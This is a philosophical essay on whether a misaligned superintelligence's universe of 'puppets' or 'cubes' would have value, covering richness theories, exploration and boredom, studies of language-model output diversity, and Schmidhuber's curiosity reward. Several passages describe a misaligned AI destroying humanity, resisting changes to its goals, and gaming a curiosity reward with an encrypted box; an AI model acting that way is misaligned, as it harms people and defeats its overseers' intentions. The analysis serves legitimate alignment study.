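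The hopeful side of the dispute about AI may need only the weaker sense. People alive now can care about what the universe will contain after they are gone, just as they care about what happens to their children after they die. If they care for its own sake whether it contains puppets or cubes, that may be reason enough to prefer the puppets. But in this weaker sense, someone who thinks carefully about both universes and has no preference hasn't overlooked any fact about them.

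### Moore's retreat and Frankena's list

Moore himself soon gave up most of this claim. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he still thought unseen beauty had some value, but he called it negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912, in *Ethics*, he thought nothing could be an intrinsic good unless it contained some feeling together with some other form of consciousness, which rules out the beautiful world. Thirty years later he said he preferred *Ethics* to *Principia* because it was clearer and contained fewer invalid arguments.

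The argument depends on a judgement that readers are supposed to find almost irresistible on reflection. Its inventor stopped making that judgement after reflecting on it, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because readers can still compare the two worlds as easily as they could in 1903.

Frankena's list of goods, which Yudkowsky cites, also fits the later Moore better than the earlier one. Its full entry for beauty is "beauty, harmony, proportion in objects contemplated", which implies that someone is contemplating them. Novelty shares an entry with adventure, and an adventure needs someone to have it. Frankena seems to mean that it is good for a life to contain new things, not that a universe is better if its objects differ from one another. A person could enjoy a life full of novelty in a fairly uniform universe, by travelling or learning mathematics, and the puppet galaxies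 could produce new sentences forever without adding novelty to any life.

The list is evidence about what people value, and it might leave something out. But anyone who defends an empty universe by citing our love of novelty has to explain why that love should extend to novelty that nobody encounters.

### Unity in variety

Richness theories are attempts to explain what beautiful landscapes, living things and good lives have in common. Robert Nozick's answer was organic unity, the unifying of diverse material. In a passage quoted in *Value Monism, Richness, And Environmental Ethics* (Kelly 2014), he says that a thing's organic unity increases with the diversity of its material or with how unified that material is, if the other stays the same. Nozick noticed that this ranks people above other animals, animals above plants and plants above rocks, which is roughly how most of us rank their value.

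Peter Miller had brought a similar idea into environmental ethics in *Value as Richness* (1982). He thought most theories of value were too concerned with psychology to account for the widespread conviction that nature has value apart from its use to us. Kelly makes the same criticism and proposes a more ambitious solution. He argues that because we can compare the value of love, knowledge and a rainforest, they probably share a single property that makes them valuable, just as we can compare the weights of a person and a planet because both have mass.

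He first writes this property as R = U × V, or richness equals unity times variety. A blank canvas scores very low because it has almost no variety, and a random jumble does too because it has almost no unity. But the members of a collection are unified to the extent that they share properties and varied to the extent that they don't, so more variety means correspondingly less unity. If the two are exact inverses, everything in the universe gets the same score.

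Kelly's solution is to look for variety in the thing itself and unity in the best explanation of it. His simplest example is the Fibonacci series, which begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The terms keep changing, but a single rule, adding the previous two, produces every term after the first two. He finds something similar in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, where the language matures as the hero does, so one principle accounts for big changes of style. The explanation has to be a law-like pattern rather than an account of how the thing came about, since, as Kelly points out, the *Mona Lisa* would be just as rich if it had come into existence by chance.

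Mikkelson (2014), in *Richness Theory*, concludes that everything has intrinsic value, in an amount that depends on how varied and harmonious it is inside. This value doesn't require an observer. Kelly first set out the theory in a 2003 doctoral thesis, and Mikkelson makes strong claims for it. He says that richness theory has superseded sentientism, the view that only beings with feelings have intrinsic value, and he compares Kelly's achievement to those of Copernicus and Darwin.

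Richness theorists propose more modest measurements, taken from biology. Mikkelson has suggested counting an organism's types of cell as a rough guide to its richness. According to an account of his work from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, his equation for the value of an ecosystem includes diversity, diminishing returns and the relative brain size of the animals in it. A puppet has no cells or brain, but these measures are only stand-ins for richness, and Mikkelson could devise others for puppets. However, the theory's best evidence is that it ranks living things in a sensible order. Most of those at the top are conscious, so the ranking would look much the same if their value came from consciousness instead of richness.

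### Variety, disease and torture

A simpler proposal is that variety itself is good. Baum and Owe trace this idea back at least to Thomas Aquinas, who remarked that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not necessarily better than one angel and one stone. They start from Stirling's definition, on which diversity depends on how many categories a system's elements fall into, how evenly the elements are spread among them, and how different the categories are. Cubes all fall into a single category, so they have no diversity. Puppet shows fall into many categories if we count each utterance as its own, but these categories are not very different from each other.

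Baum and Owe adapt Moore's method to isolate small amounts of diversity. They imagine a space capsule that survives the destruction of everything else in the universe. They conclude that many kinds of diversity have some intrinsic value, but that it may be weak compared with other values. They also report that their intuitions are sometimes unclear and sometimes differ between the two of them.

Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that a love of diversity can't explain why environmentalists care so much about extinctions. In Baum and Owe's summary, losing a few species from a world with a great many would reduce diversity only slightly, yet some environmentalists are dismayed by any extinction. Baum and Owe reply that this shows only that such people also value other things, perhaps each species for itself. That is a fair reply, but it offers little comfort about AI, which could preserve diversity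 while destroying those other things. If a machine replaced every species on Earth with an equally diverse set of mechanical puppets, diversity would be unchanged, but hardly anyone who loves tigers would feel that the puppets had made up for their loss.

Too much variety could also be bad. McShane imagines a natural world whose contents are so numerous and different that it has hardly any unity or cohesion. Baum and Owe answer that excess diversity is bad only because it stops an ecosystem from functioning well. Nozick and Kelly could answer more directly that the loss of unity is itself a loss of value. Theories like theirs handle McShane's case better than a theory on which variety is good by itself.

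Harmful things are a harder problem. If richness is good in itself, some of them have some intrinsic value, because they are both varied and well organised. The malaria parasite takes different forms in the mosquito, the human liver and human blood, and each stage prepares for the next. A well-designed instrument of torture has many parts, all serving one purpose.

A richness theorist can accept this and say that the harm they do is much greater, but that they would do no harm in an empty universe. A torture rack with nobody to use it on would still be ingeniously made, and we may be reluctant to admire it because we remember what it is for. This objection to the value of lifeless complexity is therefore weaker than it first appears.

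It counts more strongly against the claim that richness is the *only* good. In Kelly's formula neither unity nor variety can be less than zero, so nothing can have a negative score. Consider a universe of conscious victims whose torments are endlessly varied but all follow from a single cruel principle. Even if agony makes a mind less varied and less coherent, as Kelly might say, that mind is still far richer than a cube, so his formula would rank this universe above the one tiled with cubes. Nearly everyone would choose the cubes. Richness can at most be one good among several, and the badness of suffering must be able to outweigh it.

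### Floridi's information objects

Luciano Floridi attributes worth to everything that exists, on different grounds from Mikkelson's. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he describes people, statues and chess pieces as "information objects", meaning packages of data and rules for how they behave. A pawn, for example, is a colour, a position and a few permitted moves, and a cork can replace a missing wooden piece. An object doesn't need to be complex to qualify, because Floridi doesn't mean information in the sense of bits. He claims that every information object has a minimal intrinsic worth, which more important considerations can override.

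Floridi argues for this by taking away the properties of a woman called Mary until only her corpse is left. He thinks we still owe the corpse some respect, just as Achilles was wrong to abuse Hector's body. A corpse doesn't reason, feel or live, so we must owe it respect for some more general reason. Floridi suggests the reason is that it is an information object.

But a corpse has a history, and we may respect it because of the woman who lived or the people who miss her. A body that formed by accident on an empty planet would be a better test, and we would probably respect it much less.

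Floridi also adapts an argument by Paul Taylor, who held that a living thing has intrinsic value because it can be benefited or harmed and its flourishing is good. Floridi replaces "benefited or harmed" with "enhanced or damaged", which also applies to statues and databases. His argument then requires that the thing's existence be good, which his critics deny. Himma, in *There’s something about Mary*, finds the arguments insufficient and the conclusion implausible by ordinary intuitions. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, also criticises the approach and proposes an alternative.

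Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, not physical disorder. His laws forbid causing it and require us to prevent it, remove it and enrich the "infosphere", the whole environment of information objects. *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics* characterises evil actions as those that increase this entropy. By this standard, a misaligned superintelligence that dismantles the sun and all the planets does evil, whatever it builds with the pieces. But each cube it makes is a new information object with a little worth of its own. Only the instruction to enrich the infosphere gives Floridi a clear reason to prefer the puppets to the cubes.

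### How the puppets and the cubes compare

The table applies these views to the cubes, which represent the tiled future, and to Soares's puppet shows, which represent the intricate future without minds. It leaves out the killing that comes before both futures. The philosophers did not discuss these cases, so the entries are inferences from their general claims.

| View | Cubes | Puppet shows |
|---|---|---|
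| Sidgwick, and Moore in 1912 | No value | No value |
| Moore in 1903 | Little or none, unless a lattice of cubes is beautiful | Some, if the shows are beautiful |
| Baum and Owe on diversity | None from diversity | Some, but probably weak |
| Kelly | Very little, for lack of variety | Depends on how well one explanation unifies them |
| Mikkelson | A little | More, if the shows are harmonious as well as varied |
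| Floridi | A minimal worth for each cube | A minimal worth for each puppet, and more if they enrich the infosphere |

Moore's entry for the puppets is uncertain because Soares doesn't describe them as beautiful. Dances that satisfy the AI's drives might look to us like a twitching heap of limbs. Moore's argument would then give no reason to want them, and might even favour the cubes.

How much organic unity the puppets have depends on what kind of unity we mean. Kelly distinguishes an old tradition in which the parts of a good whole depend on one another. Aristotle said that in a well-made tragedy, moving or removing any part would disturb the whole. The puppet galaxies fail this test badly. If a million theatres vanished, the rest would carry on much as before, except for any changes in what the puppets said about their new surroundings. Removing all the insects from a forest would disrupt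 it far more.

The puppets do better on Kelly's own account, because one set of drives explains the form of all the dances. He sees a similar unity in living things, since most of an organism's parts, such as a liver or a wing, make sense as contributions to survival and reproduction. Perhaps the AI's drives can unify a billion dances in the same way.

But the puppets' words depend chaotically on their surroundings, so one of them may say a particular sentence because a speck of dust drifted to the left. That cause doesn't show why the variety is not arbitrary, which is the kind of explanation Kelly wants. Joyce's hero, by contrast, speaks differently at twenty than at five because he has grown up. As Soares describes them, the shows share a pattern filled in with something close to noise, and the noise accounts for much of their variety, so they would count for less on Kelly's theory than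 their endless new lines suggest.

A defender of the puppets could fix this by changing the parable. Suppose the AI's drives led it to stage one enormous drama across many galaxies, in which every scene was connected to another and every line was there for a reason, but nobody was conscious of any of it. The performance would score very highly on both Aristotle's test and Kelly's formula, perhaps higher than any human work of art. Anyone who still thinks it worthless has to deny that organic unity is enough for value.

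Another difficulty for Kelly's theory is that richness may be too easy to produce. He quotes Leibniz's view that God chose the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in what follows from them. In Conway's Game of Life, a large enough grid can contain working computers and patterns that build other patterns. A galaxy-sized machine running it would combine great variety with an extremely short explanation. A civilisation has great variety too, but much of it comes from historical accidents that no short law explains, so the machine might well be richer by Kelly's definition. He could reply that a civilisation varies in more important ways than a grid of black and white squares. But he would then need a way to decide which kinds of variety are important, which his formula doesn't provide.

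## Would a superintelligence want novelty, or only use it?

Even if richness is good in itself, that is only reassuring if a misaligned superintelligence would create it. Many people think it could hardly avoid doing so, because an intelligent agent has to try new things to learn about its surroundings. An agent that was content to repeat itself would get stuck with poor methods. On this view, any superintelligence would be curious and easily bored, whatever else it wanted, and its universe would stay varied.

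Hardly anyone doubts that a superintelligence would explore. The dispute is about whether it would explore because it liked new things or only because they were useful to it, in which case it might one day stop.

### Exploring without curiosity

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that curiosity is useful and that animals probably evolved it for this reason. Knowledge often turns out to matter in ways nobody foresaw, and an agent with no interest in learning might die because it didn't know some fact. But they think the hopeful argument wrongly assumes that an agent must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything. An agent can also investigate because it has worked out that doing so tends to be useful.

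Human curiosity is more than an urge to investigate. We also enjoy satisfying it, approve of that enjoyment, and feel some kinship with a raccoon trying to open a sealed container, though this kinship doesn't help open the container.

Decision theorists call the useful part the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects its decisions to turn out if it learns something before choosing. In symbols:

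VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U | a, e] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here U measures how well things go by the agent's own standards, a is an action it could take, and e is an answer it might get. The first term is the best the agent could do after each possible answer, averaged according to how likely each answer is. The second term is the best it can do without asking.

If asking a question uses no resources, the answer's practical value can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore it. The value is zero when the agent would do equally well by acting the same way whatever the answer was. Many of us would love to know, out of curiosity, whether there is life on Schwitzgebel's hidden planet, although nothing we do could ever depend on it. The answer would have no value to an agent that wants information only for its use.

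Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that a machine could find buried treasure by calculation. They are answering the objection that a curious person may poke at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find gold, while a calculating machine would see no benefit in it. They reply that people don't really poke at things for no reason. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes us very curious and a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, but nobody is intrigued to wake up and find their hand still attached to their wrist. Our instincts reflect what was worth investigating in the past. A machine could study the same history, notice that odd things sometimes prove useful in unexpected ways, and set aside some effort to check them when doing so takes few resources.

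A superintelligence might well seek out useful knowledge better than we do. People were satisfied for a long time with the idea that an angry Thor throws lightning. The mathematics that explains lightning is far more useful, but it often bores students because evolution hasn't had time to make us find it exciting.

### One trial, then never again

An agent that knows what information is worth also knows when to stop looking for it. The standard example is a row of levers that pay out different amounts. Each time the agent pulls an unfamiliar lever (exploration), it gives up a pull of the best lever it knows about (exploitation).

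Suppose there are two levers. One always gives a reward of 0.6. The other is untried, with a 30% chance of always giving 1 and a 70% chance of always giving 0. The first pull of the untried lever is worth 0.3 on average, half as much as a pull of the safe one, but it also shows for certain which lever is better.

With n pulls left, an agent that sticks to the safe lever gets 0.6n. If it tries the other lever once and then uses whichever is better, it can expect

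0.3 × n + 0.7 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42

This is more than 0.6n when n is greater than 3.5, so the trial is worth making if at least four pulls remain. The trial lowers the expected payment by 0.3 on the first pull and raises it by 0.12 on each later one. That 0.12 is the value of information for a single pull, because knowing the answer without a trial would raise the expected payment from 0.6 to 0.72.

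| Pulls left | Always use the safe lever | Try the other lever once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.78 |
| 100 | 60 | 71.58 |

After that one pull, the agent never explores again. It has learned the reward from each lever, so no further trial could change its choice. With a billion pulls available, it would experiment once and then repeat the same action 999,999,999 times.

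A richer world mostly delays this ending rather than preventing it. An agent might face a very long row of levers, each with a different fixed reward, arranged in random order. After k trials, the chance that the next lever beats all the earlier ones is 1/(k + 1), because the best of k + 1 levers is equally likely to be anywhere among them. By the millionth trial, the chance is one in a million. On average, an agent that tried a million levers would find a new best only about 14 times, counting the first. Searching forever might be worthwhile if rewards had no upper limit and time never ran out, but a real agent has finite matter and energy.

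Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It describes the same pattern on a larger scale, with a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can rule out sugar cubes in advance, but it can't calculate the best recipe, so it has to experiment. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, without repeating any. Once further improvements became too small to matter, it would use all the other galaxies to make the best recipe and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

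For a million years, this AI would seem to support the hopeful side. Its experimental galaxy would contain a great variety of things, even if they were all cheesecake. Someone who inspected the AI then could easily conclude that it valued novelty.

The result depends on how the AI scores outcomes. This one counts cheesecakes, weighted by tastiness, with no penalty for repeats. If each extra copy of a recipe were worth less than the last, it would make many kinds. Yudkowsky and Soares call the example a simplification and expect real AIs to have wildly complex preferences. Elsewhere on the page they imagine a mind with 200 strange desires, including one for symmetry and one for computer code that uses memory elegantly. But even 200 desires needn't produce much variety, because if the AI adds up its scores and one desire takes far fewer resources to satisfy than the others, it may put nearly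 all its resources into that one.

### Boredom as a goal

Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He expected a paperclip maximiser to put a lot of effort at first into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the search produced less, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips by the best method it had found so far.

People want novelty for its own sake because evolution made it a goal, though a policy of seeking it when useful would have been enough. Our ancestors benefited from trying new things, just as they benefited from having sex, and we now want both even when they bring no evolutionary benefit, as when people do crosswords or use birth control. Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would most reduce the value of the future.

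He wants to preserve a fairly specific kind of boredom. Nobody should get bored with breathing, or with the habit of changing their beliefs to fit the evidence. But playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be dreadful, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Like the researchers who define novelty by compression progress, he roughly counts an activity as new only if it can still teach somebody something.

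He imagines aliens without this kind of boredom. They might spend their entire history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found, while unconscious machines looked for a better one. Other aliens might notice smaller differences than we do and be happy with the recoloured pixels. Still others might be so easily bored that, after looking at one day in one human life, they would see no reason to look at anybody else's.

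The first commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asks whether this is the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, noting that many people are content to keep winning in the same way year after year, and buy a new car every year for status rather than to learn anything. Another reader mentions people who happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. These are good points, and they raise a problem for both sides. If the human appetite for novelty is this easily satisfied, even a machine that copied it exactly might build a fairly repetitive universe.

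Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a superintelligence without curiosity would not choose to acquire it, even though it would know that discovery is delightful. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes, for example, would refuse to make itself capable of happiness, even if it knew that its future self would be glad of the change. A paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for the same reason.

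A superintelligence that already investigated whatever was worth investigating would not be tempted to make itself curious. It would see a drug that made discovery delightful much as people would see a drug that made opening car doors delightful. People already open car doors when they want to get into their cars, and the drug might make them keep opening and closing the doors instead. An agent can also do something well without enjoying it, as the chess program Stockfish does when it plays better than any human.

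This is a convincing reason to think an AI without a taste for novelty would not choose to develop one. It does not rule out that the AI might have such a taste from the start.

### Rivals and surprises

Some critics think Yudkowsky needn't worry about boredom. Getting stuck in a loop is a common way to fail, so nearly any capable agent will learn to avoid it, just as nearly any agent will want matter and energy. On this view, a machine will acquire boredom as it becomes competent, so nobody needs to program it in.

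An agent has a use for boredom with its methods but not with its goals. A machine that wants gold will soon lose interest in a research project that never leads to better drills, but it won't lose interest in gold. People can also tire of things they like for their own sake, such as a favourite song, and this kind of boredom keeps human life varied. The machine's boredom is only useful for finding better methods, so it disappears once the machine has found the best drill it can make.

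Competition could keep exploration going for longer. A superintelligence that ruled everything could settle into a routine, but one with rivals would have to keep learning because the rivals would be learning too. In the lever example, suppose somebody replaced the untried lever with a new one, at the same odds, every thousand pulls. The agent would have a reason to experiment for as long as the replacements continued. But only one pull in a thousand would be an experiment, so the amount of variety would depend on how fast the world changed.

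Animals offer some support for this idea. Parrots and dogs suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and sea urchins seem content to sit still. The animals that get bored tend to have big brains, long lives and changeable surroundings, so they have more to gain from learning. Perhaps any mind that won a long competition in a changing world would get bored too. However, we are guessing from the spider's stillness that it isn't bored. Parrots also need feelings to motivate them because they can't calculate the value of information. Competition favors whatever learns best, and among superintelligences that might be minds that calculate this value instead of relying on boredom.

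The competition also has to continue. It would end if one AI defeated the others or if they made a treaty that none of them could break, and it would become much weaker once they had all reached the limits of technology. Until then, the variety would consist of whatever helped an AI win, which might be many kinds of weapons.

A more unusual argument, from 2026, is that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would fill the universe with diverse intelligences, because paperclips can't defend themselves. An AI that spreads through space doesn't know what it will meet, so it needs something more flexible than paperclips to deal with surprises. It would also have to station minds close to everything it owned, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and instructions from the centre would arrive long after an attack. These minds would adapt to different conditions and become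 distinct individuals, even if they all still wanted only paperclips.

The point about distance seems right, but it doesn't establish how many minds there would be. An AI that wanted paperclips would create as few minds to guard them as it safely could. The argument's supporters admit that the share of matter used for minds would depend on how urgently the AI had to respond to new threats. Diversity would also be risky for the AI, because minds that developed in different ways might come to want different things. It might prefer to make a billion copies of one thoroughly tested mind and give every copy the same large library.

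The guards would probably outlast the cheesecake experiments, since an agent can go on fearing surprises after it has finished improving its recipes. But the AI would need them less over time, because the expansion of space will eventually carry distant galaxies out of one another's reach. Once it had explored its own region thoroughly, it would have no strangers left to worry about, only accidents and a possible rebellion by its guards. It's also far from clear that the guards would be a good thing, because a universe full of conscious, permanently anxious guards might be worse than an empty one.

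### When a useful habit becomes a goal

Lasting variety seems more likely if training leads an AI to value exploration for its own sake, as evolution led humans to. This might happen if developers reward a system for exploring because exploration helps it learn. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about what to investigate.

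They still think plain calculation is the most likely outcome, and suggest that even an AI with a basic drive for curiosity might replace that drive with something more efficient. They are more confident that an AI's curiosity, if it had any, wouldn't closely resemble ours.

The suggestion about replacement is hard to reconcile with their story about titanium cubes. An AI that valued exploration for its own sake would foresee that an efficient calculator would stop exploring once there was nothing useful left to learn, so it would reject the change for the same reason that the cube-maker rejects happiness. The replacement would appeal only to an AI that already regarded its curiosity as a tool or cared more about other goals. So if training did produce a terminal desire for novelty, we should expect the desire to last and the universe to stay varied in whatever sense the AI cared about.

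An AI's sense of what is interesting might differ from ours. It could be as fascinated by recoloured pixels as a child is by a new game. What an AI would build if curiosity were its main goal is a separate question, but we can test whether present-day training produces any taste for variety.

### What today's models do when left alone

Language models are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do with a galaxy. They learn mainly from human writing, companies then train them to be helpful assistants, and nobody has put them in a position to choose between a complex universe and a monotonous one. But they are the most capable general-purpose systems available, and researchers have studied how varied their output is.

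The best-known results are discouraging. In the main study of *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model, using settings that allow plenty of randomness. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. Answers to randomly chosen requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

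Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that "time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas but are both short English metaphors about time. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues now describe their low scores for random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

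Nobody knows how people would compare with language models. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in about 80% of a new sample of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, but humans have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot study but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also found that a different request can produce more variety. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how varied the answers were. But the estimated number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, so the models may have found new ways of saying much the same things.

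However, these experiments don't test for boredom. A model that answers the same request 50 separate times has no memory of its earlier answers, so it has no chance to get tired of rivers. A person who forgot every conversation as soon as it ended would probably repeat themselves too.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles per run. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. In four, it experimented on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's o3 began by reading about ant colonies and ended by debugging an algorithm it had designed, in which simulated ants leave a chemical that repels other ants.

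This looks more like curiosity, and the models did move from one idea to another within a run. But their range across runs was narrow. All six runs with the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 did a different kind of thing each time. Szeider also used settings with little or no randomness, which would make the runs more alike. More importantly, he described each model in its instructions as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the runs don't show that the models would explore without being told to.

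Conversations between two copies of the same model come closer to testing what happens over time. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, meaning a state that a system tends to drift into from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the result: more than 90% of these conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a tiny vocabulary. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, opens with a sample: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

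The effect appears in models from several companies, but not in every model. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five conversations of 60 messages for each of seven models. Four models, including ones from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached the blissful state in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four, to judge which conversations had reached the state.

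Models that avoid bliss may still settle into habits. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics against copies of themselves for 20 turns. The conversations began in much the same way, but each model gradually moved towards its own style, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when the researchers asked for a discussion without opposing roles. The most common topic also seems to vary between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of later tests by Anthropic, lists consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6, in about 46%.

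None of this looks like a mind that can't bear repetition, but it may not show a preference for repetition either. Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly exaggerated version of its partner's enthusiasm until only enthusiasm is left. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also settles on a single note, though neither device has a preference for it.

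In one version of Anthropic's test, the models could end the conversation. According to the company's account, reproduced in the science magazine Nautilus, they still discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but usually left after about seven turns, before the emojis and silence began. This is the closest thing to boredom in any of these experiments. But the models may just have been following the pattern of the human conversations they learned from, which usually end soon after everybody has said thank you.

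## What would an AI rewarded for curiosity fill the universe with?

Suppose an AI wanted novelty for its own sake because its makers had made curiosity its main goal. What it did with the universe would depend on what counted as satisfying that curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has been working on an exact definition of curiosity since 1990. He thinks the drive it describes produces art, science and jokes, but Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI with that drive would prefer boxes of scrambled data.

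### A reward for every bit saved

Schmidhuber starts from an observer with limited memory and computing power. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he has it store everything it sees and does. A compressor looks for regularities in this history and uses them to describe it in fewer bits. A controller chooses what to do next, and it receives a reward whenever the compressor improves:

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

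Here h is the history so far, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after some learning, and C is the length of the description each one gives. The length of the shortest possible description is the history's Kolmogorov complexity, but a real observer can't be sure of finding that description, so the reward depends on the best one it has found. Both compressors have to describe the same history, because new data would otherwise lengthen the description and hide the improvement.

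For example, suppose the observer stores the first thousand square numbers, from 1 to 1,000,000, in 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. If the observer then notices the rule, it can replace the list with a program of perhaps 200 bits, and it gets a reward of 19,800 for the bits saved. It gets no reward for the next square number, because the rule already predicts it.

An agent that sits in the dark earns no reward, because its record of what it has observed is already about as short as it can be. An agent that watches static has a very long record that it can never shorten. Schmidhuber concludes that both would be bored. An agent earns reward only from data with a pattern that it hasn't found yet but can learn.

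Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that observer is still finding shorter descriptions. On this view, someone choosing a song should avoid both one they have just heard ten times and one so strange that it sounds like noise. They should pick an unfamiliar song with a pattern they can learn, although they will eventually tire of that too. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is less obvious, and that people who have studied its rules tend to like it more.

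Science fits the theory easily. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols, and it shortens the description of every falling apple. Schmidhuber thinks jokes work similarly, by joining familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts. He also says that when he learned to juggle after the age of 25, he saw an idiotic grin in the mirror whenever he improved.

Schmidhuber's examples from art include his own drawings, such as a butterfly in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007). Every line of the butterfly is part of a circle, and a simple rule determines where the circles go. He says people who understand the rule tend to appreciate the drawing more.

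A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Schmidhuber speak, asked where the compression was in a Jackson Pollock painting. Simple fractal equations may lie behind the drips, but people enjoy the paint, not the equations. Schmidhuber also sets aside the pleasure of a song that reminds somebody of their first kiss, because that pleasure doesn't come from learning a pattern. So his theory explains well why we get tired of a song, but it leaves out much of what we loved about it.

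### The noisy television

In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious machines more when they predicted badly, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. By 1991 he had noticed that this would attract a machine to anything random, since it would keep making errors there forever, so he began to reward improvements in prediction instead.

Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem. Many still reward prediction error, and it often works well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations with prediction error as their only reward. One version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the 48 Atari games. Another found 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the beginning, which they had already seen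 many times. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

To test the problem with noise, Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms in which the agent started as far as possible from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

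Suppose the television has 1,024 equally likely channels. Even an agent that knows all of them lacks 10 bits of information about which one will come next, so it can earn 10 bits under the old reward every time it presses the button. Under Schmidhuber's later reward, the agent would earn something only while it was learning what the channels looked like.

Some researchers hoped that an agent would ignore noise if it paid attention only to things its own actions affected. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails if the agent has a remote control for the TV, because its actions then cause the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls the problem open and proposes a reward for learning progress, similar to the one Schmidhuber suggested in 1991.

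### A box with a secret

Rewarding compression progress avoids the noisy television problem, but a slightly more elaborate device can still exploit the reward. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, as the best and most moral goal an AI could have. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI would build something that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key.

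Suppose a box encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like noise, so the AI has to store all one million bits. The box then displays the key. The AI can now replace the million bits with the key, a 2,000-bit decryption program, and about 44 bits that mean "a million zeros." This new description takes 2,300 bits, so the AI gets a reward of 997,700, one for each bit saved. It can then wipe the memory and reuse it for another box with a new key. The second box gives a slightly larger reward because the AI already has the decryption program.

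| A million bits of | Description before learning | Description after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | About 20 bits | About 20 bits | 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |
| Output from the first box | 1,000,000 bits | About 2,300 bits | About 997,700 |
| Output from each later box | 1,000,000 bits | About 300 bits | About 999,700 |

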